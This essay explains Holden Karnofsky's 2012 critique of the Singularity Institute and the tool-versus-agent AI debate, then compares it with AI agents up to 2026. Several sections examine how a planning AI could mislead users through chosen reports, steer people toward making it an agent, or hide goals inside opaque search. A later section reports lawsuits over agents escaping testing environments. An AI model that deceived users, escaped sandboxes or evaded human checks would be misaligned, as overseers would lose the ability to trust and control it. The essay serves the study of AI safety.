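# Holden Karnofsky's 2012 "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" and its tool AI objection

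## Why GiveWell assessed the Singularity Institute, and what the post argued

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on the discussion site LessWrong on May 11, 2012. In it, he explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The essay covers much more, but readers mostly remember its suggestion that people could build a very capable AI as a tool that reports options instead of an agent that acts on them.

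Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 and looked for charities whose work was proven, cost-effective and easy to scale up, in fields such as international aid. SI, by contrast, was still pursuing "Friendly AI" in 2012, meaning benevolent AI of human level or above. Its leading researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had described in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) the design features that would make an AI benevolent.

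That goal depends on two technical ideas. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Karnofsky used the term, is a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a score, and a machine that maximizes one picks the action it expects to score highest. If the rule counts only paperclips, a world with one extra paperclip and no people scores higher than our current world.

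Karnofsky linked to the most concise summary of SI's views that he knew of, then set out his own impression of what SI believed, which runs roughly like this:

1. There is some chance that an AGI will arrive in the next 20 to 100 years.
2. It will probably have a utility function and try to maximize it.
3. It will be so much more capable than people that it can reshape the world to that end, and nobody will be able to stop it.
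4. So its utility function must be Friendly, that is, reasonably in harmony with what humans want. An Unfriendly AGI would essentially wipe out humanity, or worse.
5. Without great care the function will be Unfriendly, because the things humans value are a tiny subset of the things that are possible.
6. So someone must work out a "Friendliness theory" in time for the first strong AGI, and either build from it or give it to whoever does the building.

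In objection 1, Karnofsky doubts that anyone could carry out step 6 well enough. In objection 2, the tool AI argument, he disputes step 2. In objection 3, he doubts that the six steps describe the future at all.

### How the post came about

Karnofsky had known these ideas for five years by 2012. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, a 2016 document from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization that grew out of GiveWell Labs, he recalled meeting people from SI's circle in 2007. He found the subject fascinating but felt unqualified to judge it. He gave the most weight to the fact that people who seemed to have relevant expertise did not endorse SI. He assumed they had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to state them.

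By June 2010 enough readers had asked about SI that Karnofsky answered publicly in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame many people laughed the subject off, but he did not see SI as a strong opportunity for a donor. In the comments, he complained that arguments for focusing on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) sounded "non-contingent" to him, meaning they would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposals or the people making them.

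In February 2011, Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others at SI (Karnofsky 2011). On May 10 he spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major SI donor, and they published an edited transcript with the emails that followed (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call and reviewed a draft of the post a year later. In September 2011 GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, a project that could consider any giving opportunity in any sector, so SI no longer fell outside GiveWell's scope.

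GiveWell as an organization endorsed the decision not to recommend SI, but only Karnofsky vouched for the arguments, since colleagues who shared his conclusion had not necessarily engaged with each of them. Luke Muehlhauser, SI's executive director since November 2011, responded to a draft of the post by saying that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered by SI in clear writing. Karnofsky counted that comment in SI's favor.

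After the three objections, the post discusses SI's competence as an organization, tiny probabilities, existential risk as a cause, and what might change Karnofsky's mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of officially authorized reply. He also listed some doubts that he did not rely on: AGI might be far off or less powerful than SI supposed, and even an Unfriendly AGI might prefer to bargain with humans. He noted that humans have not managed to get rid of mosquitoes in many places where they would like to. He would have found SI's case strong if these had been the only objections.

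### Objection 1: a Friendly design would probably fail

Karnofsky imagined that SI had built an AGI and had a formal argument that its utility function was Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. If SI then switched the AGI on, he thought there was a more than 90% chance that the outcome would be as bad as what an Unfriendly AGI would bring.

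He admitted that he had no tight argument for this, but he offered an analogy from the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers still prove a scheme secure and then discover that the proof is wrong or that their formal definition of "security" missed something. Karnofsky thought an AGI could go wrong in more ways than that. The formula might fail to capture what the programmers value. It might capture their values perfectly, but those values might prove catastrophic in a way nobody foresaw. Or the formula might be fine, but the machine's model of the world might have a flaw that appears only after the machine has greatly changed its surroundings. By SI's own reasoning, a small error in any of these would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky's concerns rested on an intuition that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

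If those three failures were independent, equally likely and the only ones possible, each would need a probability of about 54% for the overall chance of failure to reach 90%. That seems too high for a design that 100 experts have checked. With ten independent points of failure, though, a 21% chance of each gives about the same result. The 90% figure therefore depends on failures that nobody has listed, and Karnofsky did say there were likely some he had not thought of.

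Yudkowsky addressed this point in his June 2012 reply. He wrote that if Karnofsky pictured SI using a mathematical proof to avoid dealing with uncertainty, then 90% was if anything too low. But he said SI wanted the proof only to keep the machine's goals stable while it rewrote its own code, and most of the safety would have to come from choosing the right thing to prove. He argued that human values are complicated, but finitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those sane, intelligent people would miss something.

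This is a sound objection to the 90% figure, since Karnofsky had no way of knowing it was 90% and not 60%. It is a much weaker answer to the worry behind the figure, because a finite problem can still be too hard to get right the first time. Yudkowsky himself wrote that he would be pretty relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong, but Karnofsky said those conditions would be missing.

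One commenter in the LessWrong thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* disputed the set-up instead, asking who had ever proposed launching such a machine without testing it. The question is fair, but small tests would not expose a flaw that appears only once the machine has remade its environment.

Muehlhauser's reply, which opens that thread, argued that Friendly AI is hard but not trying is worse, because an Unfriendly AI is then almost certain. On this view, objection 1 matters only if objection 2 identifies something safer to build. I think this logic is hard to fault.

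If careful work gives a 9% chance of a good outcome and carelessness gives 1%, the careful work is very valuable even though it usually fails. Karnofsky had nearly conceded this when he wrote that so far he had shown only that Friendliness theory could achieve a limited reduction in risk.

Other commenters in the thread objected that Muehlhauser compared only two outcomes, and that there may be a third, a world worse than an empty one. One thought the easiest way to build an AI that produces such a world would be to aim for Friendliness and get the sign of something wrong. If extinction is scored at 0, a good future at 1 and the worse-than-empty world at −L, trying for Friendliness beats not trying only if it adds more to the chance of the good future than L times what it adds to the chance of the terrible one. Nobody in the thread gave numbers for either chance, and a large enough L would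 reverse Muehlhauser's conclusion.

### Objection 3: the theory would probably be irrelevant

Objection 1 grants SI the situation it was preparing for, but in objection 3 Karnofsky doubted that this situation would arise. It seemed to him to require a sudden jump from software that beats people at some things to software that beats them at everything. He saw specialized AI spreading steadily into new domains instead. Well before AGI, such systems might make any earlier theory useless by greatly improving our ability to prepare for AGI, or they might change the world past recognition. He had told Tallinn that SI's work seemed a bit "like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

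Karnofsky argued that the theory might be wrong even if AI capabilities jumped suddenly. He had the impression that engineers could judge Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, only by whether its answers matched those of a well-informed human, and Siri, Apple's phone assistant, only by whether it helped people. If "intelligent" in practice means "does what the programmer thinks good", a competent AI may also be Friendly. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

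The crux of the 2011 call was whether SI's work would help, which is a separate question from how likely an AGI disaster is. Tallinn put the probability of humanity dying in such a disaster in double digits and compared the position to having a terminal disease, where sitting still is the worst choice. He also compared it to people trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei countered that there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what anyone expected, and that the actions people associate with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs do not help the bomb squad by thinking up ideas before it arrives. Tallinn answered that intelligence had already transformed the planet once, so the burden of proof lay with those who said SI's work could not be useful.

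In July 2012 Muehlhauser replied that the case for AI risk was disjunctive, meaning that several independent routes lead to it, so it holds even if one of them fails. He restated the case without the sudden jump, arguing that machines will eventually do most tasks, since they are easy to copy and modify, and that they will not necessarily do things we like. He wrote that research can improve the odds, and that people should start now because the work may take a long time. He also said that SI wanted a team of experts who could tell, among other things, which research would stay relevant as the technology changed, and that it did not mean to bet on one theory.

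This does remove the most fragile assumption, but the argument as a whole is still conjunctive, because all four steps have to hold and the alternative routes lie within the steps. If each step is 80% likely, the chance that all four hold is about 41%, which is plenty to justify worrying about AI. Karnofsky was asking only whether theory written in 2012 would be of any use. The answer depends mostly on the last two steps, which Muehlhauser supported least. He also did not address the point about Watson and Siri. Karnofsky accepted that a broader mission weakened the objection, but said it meant SI should meet a higher standard, since donors have less to judge an organization with broad aims by.

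The idea appeared later without the 90% figure. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists as an uncertainty whether narrower AI will change the nature of the risks before fully general AI exists, but still treats the risks as worth attention.

### "Even a small chance"

Karnofsky put the chance that the Friendly/Unfriendly distinction matters below 10%, and the chance that a Friendly design works if the distinction matters below 10% as well. Multiplying these figures, which he did not do himself, gives SI's central plan less than a 1% chance of success. Many supporters told him that, with stakes this high, even an infinitesimal chance of success would make SI the best charity.

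Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, a term from Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky's story, a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars. You are nearly sure the stranger is lying. But if you decide only by multiplying the number of deaths by the small probability that the threat is real, you have to pay, because the stranger can always name a number large enough to make the expected loss far greater than five dollars.

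Karnofsky did not object to acting on small probabilities. In the comments on his 2010 post, he said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figures. He saw Pascal's Mugging as a case where someone tells a story with no serious empirical grounding and the listener can judge its probability only as "very unlikely". The listener cannot come up with a number small enough to match, so the stakes outweigh whatever probability they assign.

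Nick Beckstead, who later reviewed the draft of the 2012 post, challenged Karnofsky on this. He argued that a voter in some swing states has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a US presidential election, yet nobody calls voting a mugging. An effort with the same chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point, an average cut of 1 in a billion, therefore need not be one either. Beckstead admitted that the analogy was imperfect, since many people vote and few work on preventing extinction. He also argued that one can be unsure of a probability and still be sure that it exceeds some minimum. Karnofsky answered that he could not comfortably set any minimum for SI's chance of success, and that someone confident of a chance above 0.01% should reach a different conclusion. This was a large concession, because it limits the charge of mugging to people whom SI's arguments have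 failed to persuade.

In 2011 he had given the intuition a formal basis, which GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* sums up as the claim that estimates cannot be taken literally when they are not robust. The method treats an estimate as a noisy measurement and combines it with what one expected beforehand. In the simplest version, where both follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is

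(s² × m + t² × x) / (s² + t²)

where m is the value one expected, t the spread around it, x the new estimate and s the size of its likely error. Take m = 0 and t = 1. A solid estimate of 2 with an error of 1 comes out at 1. A wild estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 comes out at about 0.001. Critics on LessWrong objected that bell curves rule out extreme values too quickly. A world in which one act has gigantic effects takes hardly more words to describe than a world in which it has small ones, and if one's expectations reflect that, the discount need not keep pace with the stakes.

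SI's leaders did not use the argument. Karnofsky pointed to comments rejecting it by Yudkowsky and by Michael Vassar, SI's president in 2010, and Muehlhauser wrote that SI actually claimed that the probability of a large impact is not tiny. A donor who accepts objections 1 and 3 therefore has little reason to give, because the fallback argument is no longer available and the main case requires a reasonable chance of a large impact, which Karnofsky denied.

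For donors who still cared about extinction, Karnofsky recommended a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor can recommend grants later. The fund could have "existential risk" in its name, and one person could set it up for many donors. He thought donors should not support SI merely because it was the only group working on a cause. He believed the incentive created by withholding money would probably, by itself, serve SI's mission better than a donation, though he did not want SI to go entirely without funds. Muehlhauser objected that the charity running such a fund need not follow the donor's wishes, though he granted that it often does, and that withholding money from SI would hold back improvements already under way. The strength of the second objection depends on whether a lack of money had been holding SI back. In a comment on the post, Muehlhauser wrote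 that many of SI's earlier failings were not due to a lack of money, though he thought SI needed more of it now.

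## The argument that AI could be a tool, and the replies

In objection 2, Karnofsky (2012) started from a program that most readers had used. Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore the map. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to the program's behavior, as one can to any behavior. But no such function drives the program, so it has no reason to trick the driver. He called software of this kind a tool and contrasted it with an agent, which carries out the action it has scored highest. He wrote the difference as two short sets of instructions:

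| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Given data D, find the action A that would make a quantity P largest | Show a person A, its likely consequences and other actions that score well |
| Agent AI | The same | Carry out A |

If programmers can separate the step that scores possible actions from the step that executes one, they can replace the second step with one that reports the results. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all modern software. Watson, for example, spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence itself can be separated this way, because a mind has to consider and score actions before it takes one.

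Step 1 calculates what would maximize P, but nothing instructs the tool to bring that about. Karnofsky therefore thought it was a mistake to describe a tool as "wanting" anything. His main inference was that there was no reason to expect its summaries to be deceptive. The tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but that would be an ordinary error rather than deception.

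A tool AGI could even help with Friendliness, since people could ask it what a given utility function would lead to before they built an agent around that function. Karnofsky accepted that some routes to AGI, such as copying a human mind as a black box and enhancing it, might rule out a tool. But most of those would also rule out a hand-written utility function. So he asked which routes would let programmers design the goals but not let them replace "execute" with "report". This was a hard question for SI, because its own plan required programmers to design the goals. Karnofsky thought a programmer who launched an agent to gain power would ignore Friendliness theory too, and that the remedy was security.

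### The Google Maps AGI, line by line

The idea had taken shape a year earlier in emails between Karnofsky and Tallinn. Tallinn expected a sudden AGI to come from a program that rewrites its own code. Karnofsky offered arithmetic as a counterexample. Computers overtook people at it very quickly by running procedures that people already understood. If people came to understand prediction equally well, they could program that too. His first sketch of such a program had two lines, one to compute a prediction from the data and a hypothetical action, and one to print it.

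On May 18, 2011, he expanded it into pseudocode for a "Google Maps AGI", which both men shortened to GMAGI:

1. `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` turns the user's request into a scoring rule. It only has to understand what people want as well as a person does.
2. A loop goes through every entry in `$all_possible_actions`, which is a fixed list.
3. For each action, `prediction_function($action, $data)` works out what would happen. The data are also fixed, though there are more of them than any person could process. The function copies the human way of predicting and runs it on better hardware.
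4. `utility_function` scores the predicted outcome.
5. If the score beats the best so far, the program stores the action and its score.
6. When the loop ends, `report($leading_action)` opens a display like that of Google Maps, which breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and assumptions.

No line of Karnofsky's pseudocode sends a command to the outside world. He said that only the prediction function had to do more than people and computers could already do, and he asked Tallinn which function worried him.

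### Tools and oracles

In the same emails Karnofsky called GMAGI "a form of Oracle", but a year later he insisted that the two were different. The Oracle AI he had seen SI discuss was usually an Unfriendly AI kept in a box. Sometimes it was an AI whose utility function gives it the goal of answering helpfully, and he thought such a function would probably be as hard to write as a Friendly one. A tool has no overall goal, so in his view it needs neither a box nor a perfect utility function.

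Some LessWrong commenters replied that Karnofsky had misused the term "Oracle", which to them had always meant a system with the goal of answering questions, whether or not it was kept in a box. Others thought the tool he described was an Oracle that proposes plans. One commenter on *Tools versus agents* (2012), a post by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended the distinction between tools and Oracles. The commenter argued that an Oracle that scores itself on answering questions in general can gain from changing things beyond the question at hand, while a tool only reports which plans score highest on P.

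The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the words "oracle" and "tool" in a way that resolves much of this dispute. According to the LessWrong reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), his book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines an oracle as any AI that only answers questions, and says that an oracle could be a tool that is not agent-like. "Oracle" then describes what the system outputs, and "tool" describes how it works internally. GMAGI is both, and Karnofsky's case for its safety rests on how it works internally.

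### Tallinn's "master" program and the rug

Tallinn first worried that the predictor could easily be turned into an agent. He imagined a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor for which packets to send to the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere, and sends them. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop was probably easy. He had already called the predictor "enormously dangerous" because its owner could use it for any purpose. He was more afraid of a person using it to take over the world than of such a program. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people.

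So even its inventor did not think GMAGI was safe in anyone's hands. Tallinn's loop also shows that a programmer who can replace "execute" with "report" can change it back. Safety therefore depends on people leaving the tool alone, though this does not make it dangerous as built. Gwern Branwen later argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would be under strong pressure to change it.

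Tallinn's other worry was the prediction function. He suggested asking the designers of any supposedly safe oracle what it would do with a really hard question, such as whether P = NP (roughly, whether solutions that are easy to check are also easy to find), and what would stop it from causing harm while it worked out the answer. Tallinn and Karnofsky had agreed to treat GMAGI as a full AGI, better than the best human teams at every intellectual task. Its predictor would therefore have to be extremely capable, and Tallinn called it "a rug" that all the potential issues get swept under.

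Karnofsky answered that any machine that compares actions must be able to estimate their consequences without performing them, as people do. He pictured a formula that takes an action and some data and returns a prediction, and he could not see how it would interfere with the world. A formula would not interfere, but Karnofsky had no design for the predictor. He was assuming that something this capable could be such a formula, which is what Tallinn doubted.

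Tallinn finally restated Karnofsky's position as at least 99% confidence that the first AGI would be a GMAGI, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the chance of all three below 10% because there were so many conditions, and probably below 1% after weighing the other evidence. If the conditions are independent and equally likely, a 10% chance overall corresponds to about 46% for each, while 99% overall requires about 99.7% for each, and nobody could be that sure how people will use a machine that does not exist.

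Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his view, though perhaps close enough for the moment, and that one can rephrase any prediction as a long string of conditions. His doubts about SI also did not depend on GMAGI alone, because he thought it was less likely than two other outcomes: narrow AI making SI's work obsolete before any AGI existed, or the whole framework turning out to be wrong.

### Yudkowsky on planning and checking

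Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) criticized the pseudocode. The loop in line 2, which checks every possible action, is impossible to run for any serious problem. For a hypothetical problem with 20 steps and ten choices at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years. Even Google Maps does not check every route. A planner has to take shortcuts, so its answer depends on those shortcuts as well as on the scoring rule.

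Yudkowsky also doubted that running the human way of predicting on faster hardware would be enough. Researchers spent 15 years proving that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 finding a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. To do this, they had to do original research and write software that works quite differently from a brain. A planner that beats humanity at such problems would have to do the same. This supports Tallinn's suspicion, but it does not show that the planner would act on the world, because a planner that uses many shortcuts in its search can still simply report what it finds.

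Yudkowsky's point is that people may be unable to check a tool AI's report. The chess computer Deep Blue's full explanation for a pawn move would be a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm by reasoning that the protein will fold as promised. They can still make the protein and test it, as much of science does. The point has more force for plans that people can try only once, or whose harm appears late, because then they have little besides the report to go on.

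If the designers respond by requiring reports that people understand, the program must choose its words by their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from the commenter Viliam Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the program answers that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient commits suicide. The prediction was accurate, and the disease is gone at no cost. Scoring the program on outcomes instead of accuracy could favor a useful falsehood, and scoring it on the user's happiness could favor persuading the user to take drugs.

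One commenter objected that a programmer would have to build this behavior in deliberately, because a tool would normally decide what to answer separately from how to present it.

### An invented example: two routes

An invented example shows that both sides of that exchange have a point. Suppose route A takes 30 minutes and route B takes 35. If a navigation program displays these times plainly, 70% of drivers choose A, and the average trip takes 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 35 = 31.5 minutes. If the display is misleading, perhaps because it shows roadworks on B where there are none, 99% of drivers choose A, and the average falls to 0.99 × 30 + 0.01 × 35 = 30.05 minutes.

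A program that scores only routes compares 30 with 35, picks A and sends it to a fixed display. Its calculation doesn't include the expected travel time for each display, so nothing in it favors misleading anyone. A program that chooses displays by expected travel time compares 31.5 with 30.05 and picks the misleading one, although, like the first program, it can't drive the car.

Karnofsky can fairly say that deception does not follow from being good at planning. The route scorer could become far better at finding routes, and lying would still serve no purpose. But Yudkowsky is right that leaving out the "execute" instruction is not enough to make a program safe, because the deceptive program has no such instruction either. The honest program is safe because travel time does not influence its display. Designers have an ordinary reason to change that, because the average driver's trip takes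 almost a minute and a half longer with the plain display. They could add a penalty of more than 1.45 minutes for misleading displays so that the plain one scores best again, but someone would have to define "misleading".

### Armstrong and Bostrom

Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* that defining a good summary is nearly the whole problem. Suppose someone asks a tool to prevent human suffering. The top plan might in effect kill everyone but read like a list of errands, such as funding a laboratory or emailing a politician, so the user would depend on the summary to learn where they lead. If a good summary is one that people in the future will agree was good, then a plan that rewires their minds to agree scores well. Users cannot improve the rule by comparing summaries, because they do not know what is being summarized. They can train the system on toy problems and make spot checks,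 which Armstrong considered better than nothing but weak security.

He also thought a tool would favor plans that nobody would stop in time. A plan to kill people one after another would score badly because its users would become suspicious after two deaths, while a plan whose harm shows only at the end would score better. This follows if the tool scores what would happen when it gives the plan to real people, but not if it scores what would happen if people carried the plan out to the end. Commenters under the post drew this distinction, which also separates the two navigation programs. However, a tool that assumes people will carry out its plan ignores how they behave, so the plan may be useless to them. Armstrong concluded that a tool was slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much".

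In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), he added an argument that, despite the title, doesn't assume the tool wants anything. A good plan makes efficient use of whatever its user controls, including one unusually effective resource, the AI itself. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. A commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and stop would not create agents that carry on. Someone replied that a program can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still turn it into an agent.

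"Turn me into an agent" is a correct answer, but a user who reads it can say no. The danger arises when that step is in code or detail that the user cannot follow, so the argument needs Yudkowsky's point about checking plans. With that point included, the argument makes Tallinn's "master" program more worrying, because the tool's own advice could lead a careful user to build one.

Bostrom's concern in *Superintelligence* was the search inside step 1. He defined a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", which leaves open whether it exhibits such behaviour in practice. Members of the reading group in *Superintelligence 16* (2014) took him to mean that a strong enough search is more or less a goal, and that it may create agents internally that nobody meant to build. One member replied that you can pause an ordinary constraint solver halfway and predict its next steps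 exactly, even though you can't predict its result. That reader thought only opaque methods such as neural networks could produce an agent unnoticed. Another said that a tool is safer however it searches, because it does nothing until someone asks it to.

The reply about transparency narrows Bostrom's argument but does not refute it. Karnofsky assumed that programmers would write step 1 themselves and know what was in it. If they instead search for a program that performs step 1 well, they can leave out every "execute" instruction and still not know what the program contains.

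### Whether SI had neglected the idea

Karnofsky was bothered that SI had published almost nothing on why an AGI would have to be an agent. The closest he found was Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, which addresses why an AI could not just answer questions, but he thought its response was vague. Muehlhauser had conceded this gap in a comment on the draft.

Yudkowsky answered that tool AI was not an obvious enough idea for failing to address it to count as negligence. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, all early thinkers about AI, had not settled on it. The leading textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, discussed AI risk for three and a half pages without mentioning it, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil wanted people to merge with machines. A commenter countered that the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins considered tool AI the most likely path. Yudkowsky's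 list is a reasonable excuse for having no answer ready, but it is not evidence against the proposal, and he allowed that tool AI might be the right suggestion.

He also denied that most software behaves like Google Maps. A computer moves data around in memory without a user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. These examples count against Karnofsky's remark that software usually runs as a tool, but not against his claim that it could, although a trading program that waited for a person's approval would lose most of its value.

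Finally, Yudkowsky argued that a GMAGI would need the same experts. Its builders would have to give it a model of the world, find the user inside that model, and work out what their equations would make it do. He compared Karnofsky to someone who thinks that a specialist in optimizing orange sales could not help a banana company. He said he would hire mostly the same people for a GMAGI, with less emphasis on the mathematics of self-modification. This is a good answer to the claim that tool AI would make SI's research pointless. It shows that the world needs such experts, but it doesn't show that SI had them.

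### The AIXI exchange

In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run it, because it needs unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky had praised it as a design exact enough for people to see that it would kill its users and seize its own reward button. Karnofsky suggested using its equation in a tool:

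- **A.** Write a program that computes the best policy, prints it in readable form and answers questions about its effects, all by fixed methods. Include no code for carrying it out.
- **B.** Study the output and adjust the program, for instance its utility function, until the policy looks safe and desirable.
- **C.** Carry out the policy by other means.
- **D.** Repeat B and C until the policies are reliably good, and only then automate more.

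He thought this was better than working out Friendliness theory in advance because people could learn from experiments.

Yudkowsky replied that step A already fails. The programs that AIXI considers only predict its next input, a 0 or a 1. One program might represent the world internally as atoms and another as quantum fields, and nothing marks which part stands for a person. AIXI's plan is just a string of outputs, with nothing readable to print. For the same reason, a programmer can tell AIXI to maximize something about its inputs but not something in the outside world. If a system could represent its world in any way, nobody knew how to give it even a simple outside goal, such as making gliders (small moving patterns) in a toy universe like the Game of Life.

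Questions about a plan's effects are no easier to answer. If one plan for rescuing your grandmother from a burning house would destroy her music collection, a useful answer would mention that. But a list of every effect would be endless, so the program needs a way to identify the effects that matter, such as the loss of the music.

Karnofsky said he was using AIXI only for clarity. He did not think these problems trivial, but said ordinary developers solve similar ones all the time. His example was Google Maps, which works from limited inputs. A dump of its calculations would mean nothing to him, but the route map tells him what he needs to know. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the map's designers knew beforehand that drivers care about roads and travel time. An AGI that plans in every domain has no such short list of what users care about, as the music collection example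 illustrates.

Yudkowsky called arguments of this type "reference class tennis", in which each side picks its favorite comparison and stops arguing. He countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to improve film recommendations. It blended 107 algorithms, and it would be hard to find out why it recommended any particular film. He did plan to keep parts of a Friendly AI understandable to its programmers, and guessed that this might be 30% of the total difficulty. He and Karnofsky both wanted AI reasoning that people could understand, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to achieve.

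Karnofsky suspected that the Netflix team had good ways of seeing why their system recommended what it did. He asked SI for examples of existing algorithms where the tool approach had failed and developers had needed something closer to proof in advance. A commenter offered cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software. In both, a failure can go unnoticed or be impossible to undo, and SI thought the same was true of AGI. The commenter added that even in these cases, developers can run pieces of the code in isolation before they trust the whole.

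## What the AI systems built since 2012 show

By December 2026, enough AI systems existed to check several predictions from Karnofsky's post and his 2011 emails with Tallinn. He expected AGI to be a tool by default and expected people to write its central algorithm themselves. He thought a tool would let users see its reasoning and would have no reason to mislead them. He also expected narrower AI to help with the safety problem before AGI arrived.

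### Tools first, then agents

Karnofsky expected tools partly because practically all existing software could run as a tool, and partly because he guessed that people would be cautious. In the emails that he and Tallinn published, he wrote that developers would not connect such software to anything that acts until they were very confident it was safe. He considered hooking a car up to Google Maps "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

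Tallinn asked Karnofsky what would happen if several groups had competing GMAGIs, since each group would be under pressure to cut the time its machine spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed but thought this pressure hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner of a GMAGI would probably win outright. Muehlhauser similarly argued in his July 2012 reply that even if six careful teams build only tools, a seventh may build an agent, because agents are powerful. If each of seven teams independently has a 90% chance of not building an agent, the chance that none of them builds one is about 48%.

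Gwern Branwen developed this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen wrote that people want to be at their destination without driving, rather than to get good advice about a route. Human approval also takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person saves 10% of the time. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes 1.9 minutes, and removing the person saves 53%.

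The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By Branwen's account, the programs were so good by around 2007 that human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

Still, the first widely useful general systems looked more like Karnofsky's tool than like the agent SI had described. A language model such as GPT-3 takes in text and predicts what comes next. ChatGPT, as first released by OpenAI in November 2022, answered questions and left people to act on the answers. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one commenter credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing this boom, but thought Branwen was winning in the end because developers were turning language models into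 agents as fast as they could.

In April 2025 OpenAI released Codex, an agent that can inspect files, run commands and change documents. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), Codex accounted for less than 10% of the average OpenAI employee's tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) through August 2025, but more than 85% of their output tokens by June 2026. Even the company's lawyers and recruiters had switched to it. The heaviest users ran several agents for a combined total of more than 60 hours in a single day, so they cannot have watched each step.

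Token counts probably exaggerate the change, since an agent that works for hours generates far more text than a chatbot answering a question. OpenAI's employees are also hardly typical users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, but adoption was lower and more uneven outside OpenAI.

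Agents have also become able to do much longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measures a task by how long it takes a human professional. The length that agents could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months for six years, which multiplies it more than a thousandfold. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's own agents finish research tasks unaided. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

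| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, so the rise does not measure ability alone. Either way, researchers are handing over whole tasks, though more than half of these still fail or need a person's help.

Developers probably did not wait until they were very confident of safety. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general said were at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments. After one incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI added monitoring and limits on internet access but kept using agents.

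These agents also differ from the one SI worried about. A Codex user delegates a task, and the agent carries it out and stops. It has the "execute" step that Karnofsky wanted to leave out, but nobody has written it a utility function that ranks every possible state of the world. A commenter in the 2023 discussion illustrated the difference with a story Nate Soares of MIRI told in 2017 about a machine instructed to fill a cauldron. If the machine's score depends only on whether the cauldron is full, flooding the room is a good plan, because adding more water makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. The commenter expected a robot running on a language model to just fill the cauldron, and to stop if asked.

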